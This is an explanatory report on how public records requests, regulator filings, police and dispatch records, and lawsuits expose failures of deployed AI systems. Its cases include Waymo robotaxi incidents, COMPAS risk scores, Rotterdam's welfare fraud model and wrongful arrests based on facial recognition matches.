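# Public records, court filings and litigation discovery as evidence of AI failures

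## Which records exist and how they become public

Public records, court filings and documents that lawsuits force parties to make public are a main source of evidence on deployed AI failures. A deployed AI failure is an error or harmful action by an AI system, or by other automated decision-making software, in real use rather than in a laboratory test. The company that built or runs the system usually knows most about what went wrong, and its own account, whether voluntary or required by law, is called a self-report. Other people keep records for their own purposes: dispatchers log emergency calls, police officers fill in crash forms, regulators keep files on products, and lawyers for injured people set out accusations that a company then has to answer. Nobody designed these records to measure how AI fails, so using them well depends largely on knowing who wrote each one and what that person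 could see.

On February 16, 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling along Seventh Street in San Francisco when a passenger in a stopped robotaxi, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's company Waymo, opened a rear door into her path. She hit the door and then a second Waymo, and an ambulance took her to the hospital. According to The Frisc, a local news site, the press covered the crash only after she sued in June, and Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles do not include it. Waymo told the site that those reports cover only testing. The company had, however, reported a crash to the federal road safety regulator before the end of February. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an online copy of a filing that matches Hanki's crash in time, direction and circumstances, omits the day and the street. Waymo wrote in that filing that both cars were parked, but Hanki (2025),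 in her *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, alleged that the second was moving into the bicycle lane. The cars' logs, which Waymo holds, should show whether it was moving.

### The records one crash leaves

Suppose a robotaxi turning right at a city junction knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The table tracks the records from the impact to the end of a lawsuit. It describes common US practice, though details vary by state.

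| Record | Who makes it, and why | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | The car's computers and the operator's remote staff, to run and debug the service | During the crash | The company, unless a regulator or court compels it to share them |
| Emergency call and dispatch log | The caller and the dispatcher, to send help | Within minutes | The dispatch agency; others on request, where state law allows |
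| Police report | The officer who attends, for prosecutors, insurers and road statistics | Hours to weeks later | The people involved and their insurers; the wider public in some states |
| Report to a regulator | The company, because the law demands it | Days to weeks later | The agency in full; the public in redacted form |
| Insurance claim | The pedestrian or her lawyer, to get compensation | Days to months later | The insurer and the parties |
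| Complaint | The pedestrian's lawyer, to open a lawsuit | Months to years later | Anyone who asks the court for it |
| Discovery file | Both sides, because court rules oblige them to exchange evidence | Over months or years after the complaint | The parties and their experts; the public sees only what enters the court's open file |
| Verdict | A jury, or a judge sitting alone, to decide liability and damages | Often years after the crash | Anyone |

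The logs are the most detailed of these records and the hardest to obtain. They can show what the sensors detected, how the software classified the pedestrian and when it began to brake. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking data from the last seconds before an impact, but not what the software perceived. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wants these recorders to cover a longer period before a crash. In May 2026 it delayed that requirement and gave manufacturers four years to phase it in, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

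Emergency calls and police reports come from people outside the company, generally before anyone has a lawsuit in mind, so they are a valuable check on the company's account. They are limited by what the caller or officer could see. A caller can report a person on the ground, and an officer can note that a robotaxi had no driver. If the car had a human driver and driver assistance, which steers and brakes under the human's supervision, the officer usually has only the driver's word on whether the system was on. California doesn't release its crash reports to the general public, but the people involved and their insurers can read them.

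Companies write their own crash reports for NHTSA. The agency has required these since 2021 under its Standing General Order and posts a redacted copy on the 15th of each month, according to the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024). NHTSA warns in its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. Having companies write the reports also affects the wording. In a report to the California DMV, Waymo (2024) described an "alleged collision" in which a cyclist "reached out a hand and made contact" with a stationary car, dropped the bicycle and fell. Waymo said it filed the report because a media report had alleged a crash and the rider had reported an injury. The account may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the report alone.

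The insurance claim is the most private record on the list. Public records laws do not apply to a private insurer's files, so if the company pays quickly and the regulator's rules do not cover the crash, outsiders may have only the emergency call and a police form.

### Public records laws and their exemptions

A public records request is a demand for documents that a public body holds. Public records laws generally don't apply to private companies, so people can obtain a robotaxi's logs this way only if a government agency has a copy.

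The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 covers federal agencies such as NHTSA. Anyone may request records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, or longer in unusual circumstances if it explains why. In the *Voter Roll FOIA PI Opinion* (2026), a federal court explained that a requester may sue as soon as an agency misses its deadline, and that a judge can order the agency to produce records it withheld improperly. But suing is slow. One requester who sued in 2022 over NHTSA's files on Tesla lost in a September 2025 ruling.

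The right also depends on agencies keeping requests open and employing people to answer them. In August 2026 a court struck down an Energy Department policy that could have closed thousands of pending requests, according to American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that brought the case. Law & Crime reported in *'Clears this bar easily'* that a separate suit over the closure of a federal records office is going ahead.

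Each state has its own public records statute, which governs records held by police, fire and motor vehicle departments. Companies can fight release under these statutes too. In 2021 somebody asked the California DMV for Waymo's permit application, and the department told Waymo it would release the document unredacted unless the company sued. Waymo sued and won an injunction, according to The Verge (2022). The department did not oppose the injunction, and no third party objected.

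The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives public bodies 20 working days to answer a request, and the Information Commissioner hears complaints about refusals. Each EU country has its own access rules, and a 2001 EU regulation covers documents held by EU institutions.

All these laws let officials withhold some information. Under FOIA, the grounds that matter most for AI are business secrets (Exemption 4), internal deliberation (Exemption 5), personal privacy and law enforcement. Exemption 5 can cover drafts in which NHTSA staff discuss whether to investigate a carmaker. The IRS, the US tax agency, cited law enforcement to withhold much of the content of its "data cards" on AI models, and in October 2026 a judge upheld its position only in part, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. Exemption 4 has no public interest test, whereas British officials who invoke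 commercial interests must weigh them against the public interest in disclosure, and EU institutions must release a document if an overriding public interest calls for it.

### How *Argus Leader* widened the trade secret exemption

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". Most disputes are about the meaning of "confidential". In 1974 a federal appeals court in Washington defined it narrowly, and other courts adopted the definition. Business information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future or cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. In 1992 the Washington court relaxed the rule for information that companies gave voluntarily, which now counted as confidential if they would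 not customarily publish it. Information that the law compelled them to submit, such as crash reports, stayed under the stricter test.

The Supreme Court rejected the stricter test by six votes to three in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps every year. The trial court ordered disclosure after finding that release might do the stores some competitive harm but no *substantial* harm. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the statute contains no competitive harm requirement and that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning. Information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is necessary. The dissenting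 justices would have required a showing of some harm.

The ruling made confidentiality depend more on how a company handles its records than on the consequences of disclosing them. A firm that restricts access to its files and makes outsiders sign nondisclosure agreements has met most of the test. It then asks the agency to keep the files confidential. In a typical letter, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), the company asked NHTSA to withhold everything it had marked as confidential business information in a submission about eight incidents.

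The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Foreseeable Harm Standard* that, since Congress amended FOIA in 2016, an agency that withholds a record must foresee a particular harm from releasing it, even where an exemption applies. Two rulings on Tesla's files give an idea of how far this restores harm as a condition for withholding. According to the Justice Department's summary of the first, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the requester argued that leaks and owners' published teardowns of their cars had already exposed similar information. The judge held that only official disclosure of the same information counts. She added that public data can make a release more harmful if a rival could combine the two. She also held that material stays confidential until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the company's confidentiality request, even if that ruling comes late.

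In the second case, the Washington Post had requested the records. According to Mealey's, in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge let NHTSA withhold software and hardware versions and crash narratives because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. NHTSA had not shown that harm would come from releasing data on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. So the 2016 amendment has some effect, but it did not make public the narratives, the part of a report that describes how a crash happened.

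### What a lawsuit puts on paper

In a lawsuit, a court can compel a private company to hand over files that no one could get through a records request. How much of those files outsiders see depends on the stage at which the suit ends.

A lawsuit opens with the complaint, which is normally public from the day of filing and contains untested allegations. The phrase "on information and belief" marks what the plaintiff suspects but does not know first-hand, and Hanki used it for her claim that Waymo's warning system for passengers had failed. The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts). The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so a plaintiff who wins at this stage has not proved anything about the system. The briefs and the ruling are usually public.

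In discovery, the next stage, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. The lawyers exchange logs, internal emails and test results, mostly without filing them with the court. A protective order, whose terms the parties often draft themselves, usually limits who may see the material and what they may use it for. In the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, which is not about AI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Protective Order* adopted provisions that both sides had agreed on. Bloomberg Government's *Attorney in Uber Assault Cases Fined $30,000 for Data Misuse* reported that in February 2026 a judge fined a lawyer in those cases over the use of protected material in other suits against Uber. A lawyer who finds evidence of a defect may therefore be unable to share it with another victim's lawyer.

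Discovery material can become public when a party attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury, though a judge may still seal it. A trial adds testimony in open court and a verdict. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviewed disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that many ended before trial. It also found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws in a system, the parties often settled. A settlement typically ends the case with a notice of dismissal, private terms and no court findings. Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had prompted a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). It settled another suit, over a crash involving its Autopilot system and a fire truck, just before a jury could decide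 it (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, 2026).

### Four claims a record may support

It is easy to cite any of these documents as proof that "the AI failed". That phrase runs together four claims, which need different evidence:

1. *Occurrence*: the event happened. An emergency call or a police report is usually enough.
2. *Involvement*: an AI system was operating and played a part in the event. With a robotaxi this is often plain to a bystander. With driver assistance, or software that ranks job applicants, it may take the company's records to establish.
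3. *Causation*: the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, if the system had worked as it should. This generally takes logs and someone able to interpret them. A verdict gives a jury's view of legal fault, which overlaps with the engineering question without being the same.
4. *Frequency*: how often such failures happen for a given amount of use.

Establishing how often a system fails requires a count of failures, *n*, and a measure of exposure, *E*, such as miles driven, so a single incident record is not enough. The recorded failure rate is *n*/*E*. If only a share *c* of failures leaves a record, the true rate is *n*/(*cE*). For example, ten recorded crashes in two million miles is a rate of five per million miles, but if half of all crashes went unrecorded, the true rate is ten per million miles.

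Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Frisc that it would take 300 million miles without a death to be confident that robotaxis are at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A clean record over 300 million miles would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers. Even with no deaths, the 127 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported at the time could only rule out rates above about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. In January 2025 a man died in a six-car pileup in San Francisco in which one of the other cars was a Waymo, and whether to count his death depends on whether the total covers all crashes involving a Waymo or only those a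 Waymo caused.

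## Records requests about AI used by government

Public records laws reveal most about AI when a public body uses it. A county that scores defendants for risk has the scores on file, and its courts keep records of later criminal cases. An outsider who obtains both can work out how often the scores were wrong. To do the same for a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring software, an outsider would need help from a court or a regulator.

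The most basic documents are contracts and invoices, which show that a system exists and who sold it. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* mentions a $25,000 contract that a Louisiana sheriff's office awarded in 2019 to Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Manuals and policies set out how officials should use a system, so a requester can compare them with what officials did. Agencies also hold outputs, such as scores and lists of possible matches, and sometimes their own tests. Harris (2025), in *AI in Government*, quotes a Guardian report on a test that the British government released under its Freedom of Information Act. The test showed that a system for detecting benefit fraud had wrongly picked out people from some groups more than others. Officials' conversations with chatbots can also be records. The Australian Department of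 Health (2026) lists a request for about twelve weeks of its secretary's AI chat logs.

The source code and the trained model are the hardest to get, partly because the agency may never have had a copy.

### Risk scores in Broward County

In the best-known investigation of this kind, published in 2016, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, some of which defendants answered themselves. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company described the basics of its formula but called the specific calculations proprietary. Defendants could not get the calculations through the courts either, as Eric Loomis found in Wisconsin.

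ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters used COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, a state with strong open records laws. The office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist, leaving out traffic tickets and some municipal offences.

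The reporters treated a medium or high score (5 to 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They could compare predictions with outcomes for 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
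| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (medium or high scores among people with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low scores among people with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts that Northpointe defended the scores as unbiased by other measures. Northpointe relied on figures like those in the last row, which suggest that a given score means much the same for a black defendant as for a white one.

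Both sides had their numbers right, because the three rates depend on each other. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of medium and high scorers with a new arrest, and FNR the false negative rate. The false positive rate is then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different rearrest rates, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate between them. In these data the rearrest rate, *p*, was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% in both groups would still have a false positive rate of about 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

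The records could show how the errors affected each group, but not which kind of equality a court should want. An arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome data reflect that bias. County records also omit arrests made outside the county. The scores don't show whether judges followed them, so the study can't show how many people stayed in jail because of a wrong prediction. After the reporters controlled for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score, but without the formula the reporters couldn't tell which inputs were responsible.

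The study also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the reporters had applied their two-year cutoff to non-recidivists but not to recidivists. This raised the recidivism rate in the data from about 36% to 45%, though it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Someone else could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

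Seven years later, reporters obtained a model itself. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, sent more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries for the code, trained model and training data of a system that scores people who depend on public services. Only Rotterdam provided a model, and Lighthouse published its investigation with the magazine WIRED.

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank them by risk of fraud, and it investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that some investigations included home visits in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

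Rotterdam answered the first request with the source code, a list of the model's variables, its performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. It released the model file after about a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. When the reporters inspected the page's code, they found the underlying data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public got a full picture only six years after the city began using the model.

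The model took 315 facts about a person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions that ended in a number, and combined the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Because the reporters had the model, they could change one fact and see how the score changed.

They ran two kinds of test, and in both they treated the top 10% of scores as high risk. The test for "statistical parity" compared the shares of real groups in the training data, such as women and men, that the model rated high risk. A gap between women and men could come from sex itself or from something correlated with it, such as age. For "controlled statistical parity", they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and changed nothing else. Any remaining difference between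 the copies came from the model's treatment of sex.

In the controlled test, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 in the simple comparison. That factor fell to 1.09 when the reporters changed only parenthood, so most of the gap came from other traits that parents tend to share. When the reporters changed all the language variables, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. When they combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the group as a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people had combinations of traits that would rarely have occurred in practice.

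The documents also showed that the model was not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of recipients in a random sample had broken some rule, so if the evaluation reflected ordinary recipients, about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule and about two in three had not. Age was the most influential variable, and being young raised the score, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880.

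Rotterdam did not release the labels showing which people in the training data had committed fraud. Braun and colleagues could therefore show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. ProPublica had earlier obtained outcomes but not the model. An outsider needs both the model and the outcomes to explain who suffers the errors and why.

Still, the model file was enough to check some claims that the algorithm was unbiased. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, reports that Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" and that a Rotterdam alderman had said there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city's code included a script to test whether the model over-selected certain groups, but officials confirmed that they had not used it.

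By the time the investigation came out, Rotterdam had already suspended the model. The city said its own assessments had found bias it couldn't remove, even after it changed the selection of variables four times. It accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It was redesigning the system but wouldn't share details of the new model, so the most access any agency gave Lighthouse was to software no longer in use.

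Simpler tools are easier to reconstruct. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet and script that Dutch municipalities used to score benefit recipients. Over four months of records requests, reporters obtained it and rebuilt the calculations. The risk factors included working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood. By the time it published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports had investigated such systems in five European countries and found evidence of discrimination against vulnerable groups. France's social security agency told the newsroom it had never audited its model for bias. Records laws generally give access only to existing documents, so requests can't produce results for tests an agency never ran.

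### Police records on facial recognition

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database, often of mugshots, and returns the faces that look most similar. An officer then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Most departments that use the software tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before making an arrest.

The Washington Post requested police files for *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), which drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states. Its follow-up, *Arrested by AI* (2025), reviewed what departments did after a facial recognition match. The reporters used contracts, media reports and records requests to identify 75 departments that use the technology. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little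 detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

In some of these cases, officers had compared the faces themselves or shown the suspect's photo to a witness. The reporters did not count either as independent evidence, because the software picks people who resemble the culprit. A witness who sees an innocent lookalike among less similar faces will tend to choose the lookalike.

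The Washington Post identified 15 departments that had made arrests based on a facial recognition match alone, but it gives no total for those arrests. Florence, Kentucky, made four. The proportion, 15 out of 23 departments whose practice is known, is not a reliable estimate for American police in general. The records don't show whether the other 52 of the 75 departments made such arrests. If none did, the share of the 75 would be 20%, and if all did, it would be 89%. The 75 are also a small part of the total, since Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

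The newspaper also counted at least eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail over an assault near St. Louis. A detective had submitted a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, although the software's manual called for a high-quality picture. Police then steered the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, towards Gatlin's photo. Seven of the eight were black, which fits 2019 federal tests that found some software had much higher error rates for black and Asian people. But eight cases are too few to measure the disparity in arrests, and they are only the ones that happened to come to light.

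The eighth was Jason Vernau, who is white and whom the software had identified correctly. He was cashing a legitimate cheque at a Miami bank on the day of a fraud, and the bank gave police the wrong clip. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames much of the problem of wrongful arrests on lax police work, and Vernau's case supports that. In the other cases, officers could often have corrected the software's mistake by checking an alibi or waiting for fingerprints.

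The software may still be at fault. Police use it on poor images and choose from a list of candidates, and nobody has independently tested how accurate it is under those conditions. Some detectives will also predictably trust computers too much, and that is part of how the system works. The police files are good evidence that officers relied on a match and arrested the wrong person. To judge the software, an outsider would also need the original image, the full list of candidates and a record of the searches that went right.

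### Wrongful arrests that came to light later

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, wrote to a Maryland police department in April 2026 about the arrest of Kimberlee Williams. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a post about the case, Yu and Wessler counted her as the fourteenth person wrongfully arrested because of an incorrect match, though their list leaves out Vernau. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15.

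*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported in September on a Jacksonville man, called Nick in the article, whom police had wrongly accused of soliciting a child online. A November ruling concerned Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Nick, Osorio and Vernau bring the ACLU's count of 15 people to at least 18.

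At least 13 of those arrests had already happened when the Washington Post reported eight in January 2025. Even a national newspaper with many police files had therefore found at most about 60% of the cases, and that share will fall if more earlier cases surface.

Williams's case shows why such cases take so long to surface. She lived in Oklahoma. In June 2021, guards at a military base found warrants for her arrest over bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been, and she spent six months in jail. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition. The investigator told one police force about the software, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Those two forces had not run a search themselves, so a request for their facial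 recognition logs would probably have missed her case.

Police paperwork may not mention AI even when officers used it. A Louisiana detective who used Clearview to identify Randal Quran Reid attributed the identification to "a credible source" in his affidavit, according to Biometric Update. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified".

Clearing an innocent person's name can also remove evidence. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon after a false match for a crime committed more than 300 miles from his home, and the record of his arrest has since been erased. Missouri courts don't provide records of dismissed cases. In Nick's case, a judge ordered the file expunged, and a police report survived only because somebody failed to carry out the order. The people arrested have good reason to want these records gone, but the public then loses track of arrests that led to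 dropped cases. Other police records don't fill the gap. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, found that prosecutors had left the officer in Nick's case off their list of police with doubtful credibility, because the list generally covers dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes.

Many recent details come from people who sued. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps, who spent six months in jail after a match in Fargo, North Dakota, filed her case in September 2026. In Osorio's case, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the suit and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio may have been one of the four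 people in the Florence records that the Washington Post had obtained. Police files often show a risky arrest before anyone knows whether it was wrongful, and three of those four cases were still pending when the Post published.

### Finding out that a system exists

A requester has to know what to ask for and which office has it. The Washington Post reported that only seven US states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition. It also found that police in Austin and San Francisco, where local rules banned the technology, asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. Someone who asked only the San Francisco police for their software contracts would have missed those searches. In welfare, people may first hear of an automated system when the agency using it accuses them, as many did with Michigan's unemployment fraud software.

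Some governments now publish inventories of the AI they use, but these can be incomplete. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that New York State's first inventory, published on December 30, 2025, listed only 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. It included the motor vehicle department's tools for translating forms and verifying documents, but not the facial recognition the department has used since 2010. It omitted the State Police, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. It also omitted county chatbots that handle questions about benefits.

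The state's public list of AI tools has gaps partly because of the reporting rules. Agencies report on themselves, and the state's technology office does not check their answers. Agencies need only report AI that "directly impacts the public", and may ask to keep a tool off the list for privacy or safety reasons. The list omits purely internal tools, but an agency could consider a program that decides which welfare cases to investigate internal, even though it directly affects the people under investigation. The state's criminal justice agency gives counties money for police technology but doesn't track whether they spend it on AI. The director of the technology office acknowledged that the list was probably shorter than it should be.

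California's inventory was, if anything, worse. State agencies reported no high-risk uses of AI, despite public disputes over several programs. Zou reports that experts rate the federal inventory more highly because agencies must assess whether a system could harm people's rights or safety and then go through several stages of review. In Britain, an independent count found at least 55 automated tools in use by public authorities, according to the Guardian report that Harris quotes.

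An inventory is still a useful starting point for requests. New York's inventory lists Eightfold, a hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match job seekers with work. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. A requester can use the listing to ask for the department's contract and the risk assessment the department says it completed. But a tool's absence from an inventory is very weak evidence that an agency doesn't use it.

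### When agencies refuse

Even after a requester has found the system and the right agency, the agency may not have the documents. Broward County could release COMPAS scores because it had them, but the vendor, Northpointe, kept the formula. A public body that rents software may hold little more than a contract, a manual and the results. If it holds technical files, the vendor can claim that they are trade secrets.

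Fraud investigators often argue that disclosure would help people cheat. When a Dutch campaign group asked for the risk model behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, the ministry refused. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's explanation that lawbreakers would learn which data to concentrate on. The argument has some force for rules about things like the size of a bank transfer, but it is much weaker for traits people cannot change to avoid an investigation, such as age, the most influential variable in Rotterdam's model.

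Regulators' files raise a different difficulty because they contain other organisations' secrets. Companies and public bodies report personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Somebody asked the ICO for details of the reports that related to AI systems, which could have revealed failures the organisations had never announced. The ICO refused on February 17, 2026. Its published summary, *IC-476905-Y7F3* (2026), gives the outcome but no legal ground.

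British law gives the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) at least two grounds that could apply for refusing a request for AI-related breach reports. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for ICO staff to disclose, without lawful authority, information about an identifiable person or business that they obtained through their work. The Freedom of Information Act also lets the ICO refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of staff time, a limit it could easily reach if breach reports aren't labelled by technology and staff have to read each one. A request for only the number of AI-related reports by sector would largely avoid the secrecy problem, but would exceed the time limit unless the ICO had already sorted its files. The ICO also handles complaints about refusals under the Act, so a requester must complain to the ICO about its own refusal before appealing to a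 tribunal.

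## Police, fire and city records on robotaxis and driver assistance

Robotaxi companies keep their logs private, but when one of their cars stalls in front of a fire engine, public employees have to deal with it. A dispatcher logs the call, a police officer's body camera films the scene, and a resident may complain to the city. These local records cover many failures that companies don't have to report, because NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes, and a car that blocks an ambulance or ignores an officer's hand signals usually doesn't crash.

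### Emergency calls about stuck cars

On August 30, 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, and the highway patrol closed the road in both directions. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, officers escorted stranded drivers the wrong way along the highway to an exit. One of the stranded cars was a Waymo with a passenger inside. A remote worker for the company called 911 and said that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The worker wanted officers to drive the car away and find the passenger another ride, and a highway patrol officer eventually drove it out.

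The news site TechCrunch got the recording of that call through a public records request, according to The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. TechCrunch's March 2026 article *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team for moving stuck cars.

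A call like the one from Woodside is very good evidence that a failure happened and that the automated system was involved. It is a kind of self-report, but the employee made it on the spot to a dispatcher who needed the facts, and had no time to consult a lawyer. It is much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. A requester gets calls only from the agencies they ask, so six is a minimum.

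After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews. The public learned of it from body camera video released in June and described in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026).

Dispatchers also have to call Waymo, and their records of those calls show how well the company responds. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymos stalled at intersections across the city. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. In at least one case they waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymos stalled again, on a smaller scale, for two hours on July 4, 2026, according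 to a letter from a city emergency department cited in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Lists that cities keep

People rarely call 911 about near misses, so a city that wants to track them needs another way to collect reports. Austin, Texas, has logged robotaxi incidents since July 2023, using reports from residents, police and other city employees. By December 2024, the log contained 53 reports about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and 19 about Waymo, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). The city had classed nearly 30% of all the incidents as near misses.

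The log gives no mileage for either company, so its totals can't show whether Cruise's cars were almost three times as bad. Cruise had paused its service at the end of 2023, so most of its 53 reports probably date from the log's first few months. If so, a fair comparison would make Cruise look worse than the raw totals do, but nobody could say by how much without the mileage.

San Francisco's traffic control database has a category called "Driverless Car Incident", Fast Company reported in March 2026. A clerk answering a records request can therefore pull every entry filed under it with a single search. Police files on facial recognition often don't mention the software, so someone has to read them one by one. Any count of incidents from the San Francisco database still depends on whether staff remember to use the category and agree on what belongs in it.

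Fire crews sometimes record the effect of a failure too. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* describes a fire department record of a Waymo that stopped on a narrow street in the Mission district and blocked a truck answering a medical call. The crew had to reverse and take another route, which delayed them by four minutes.

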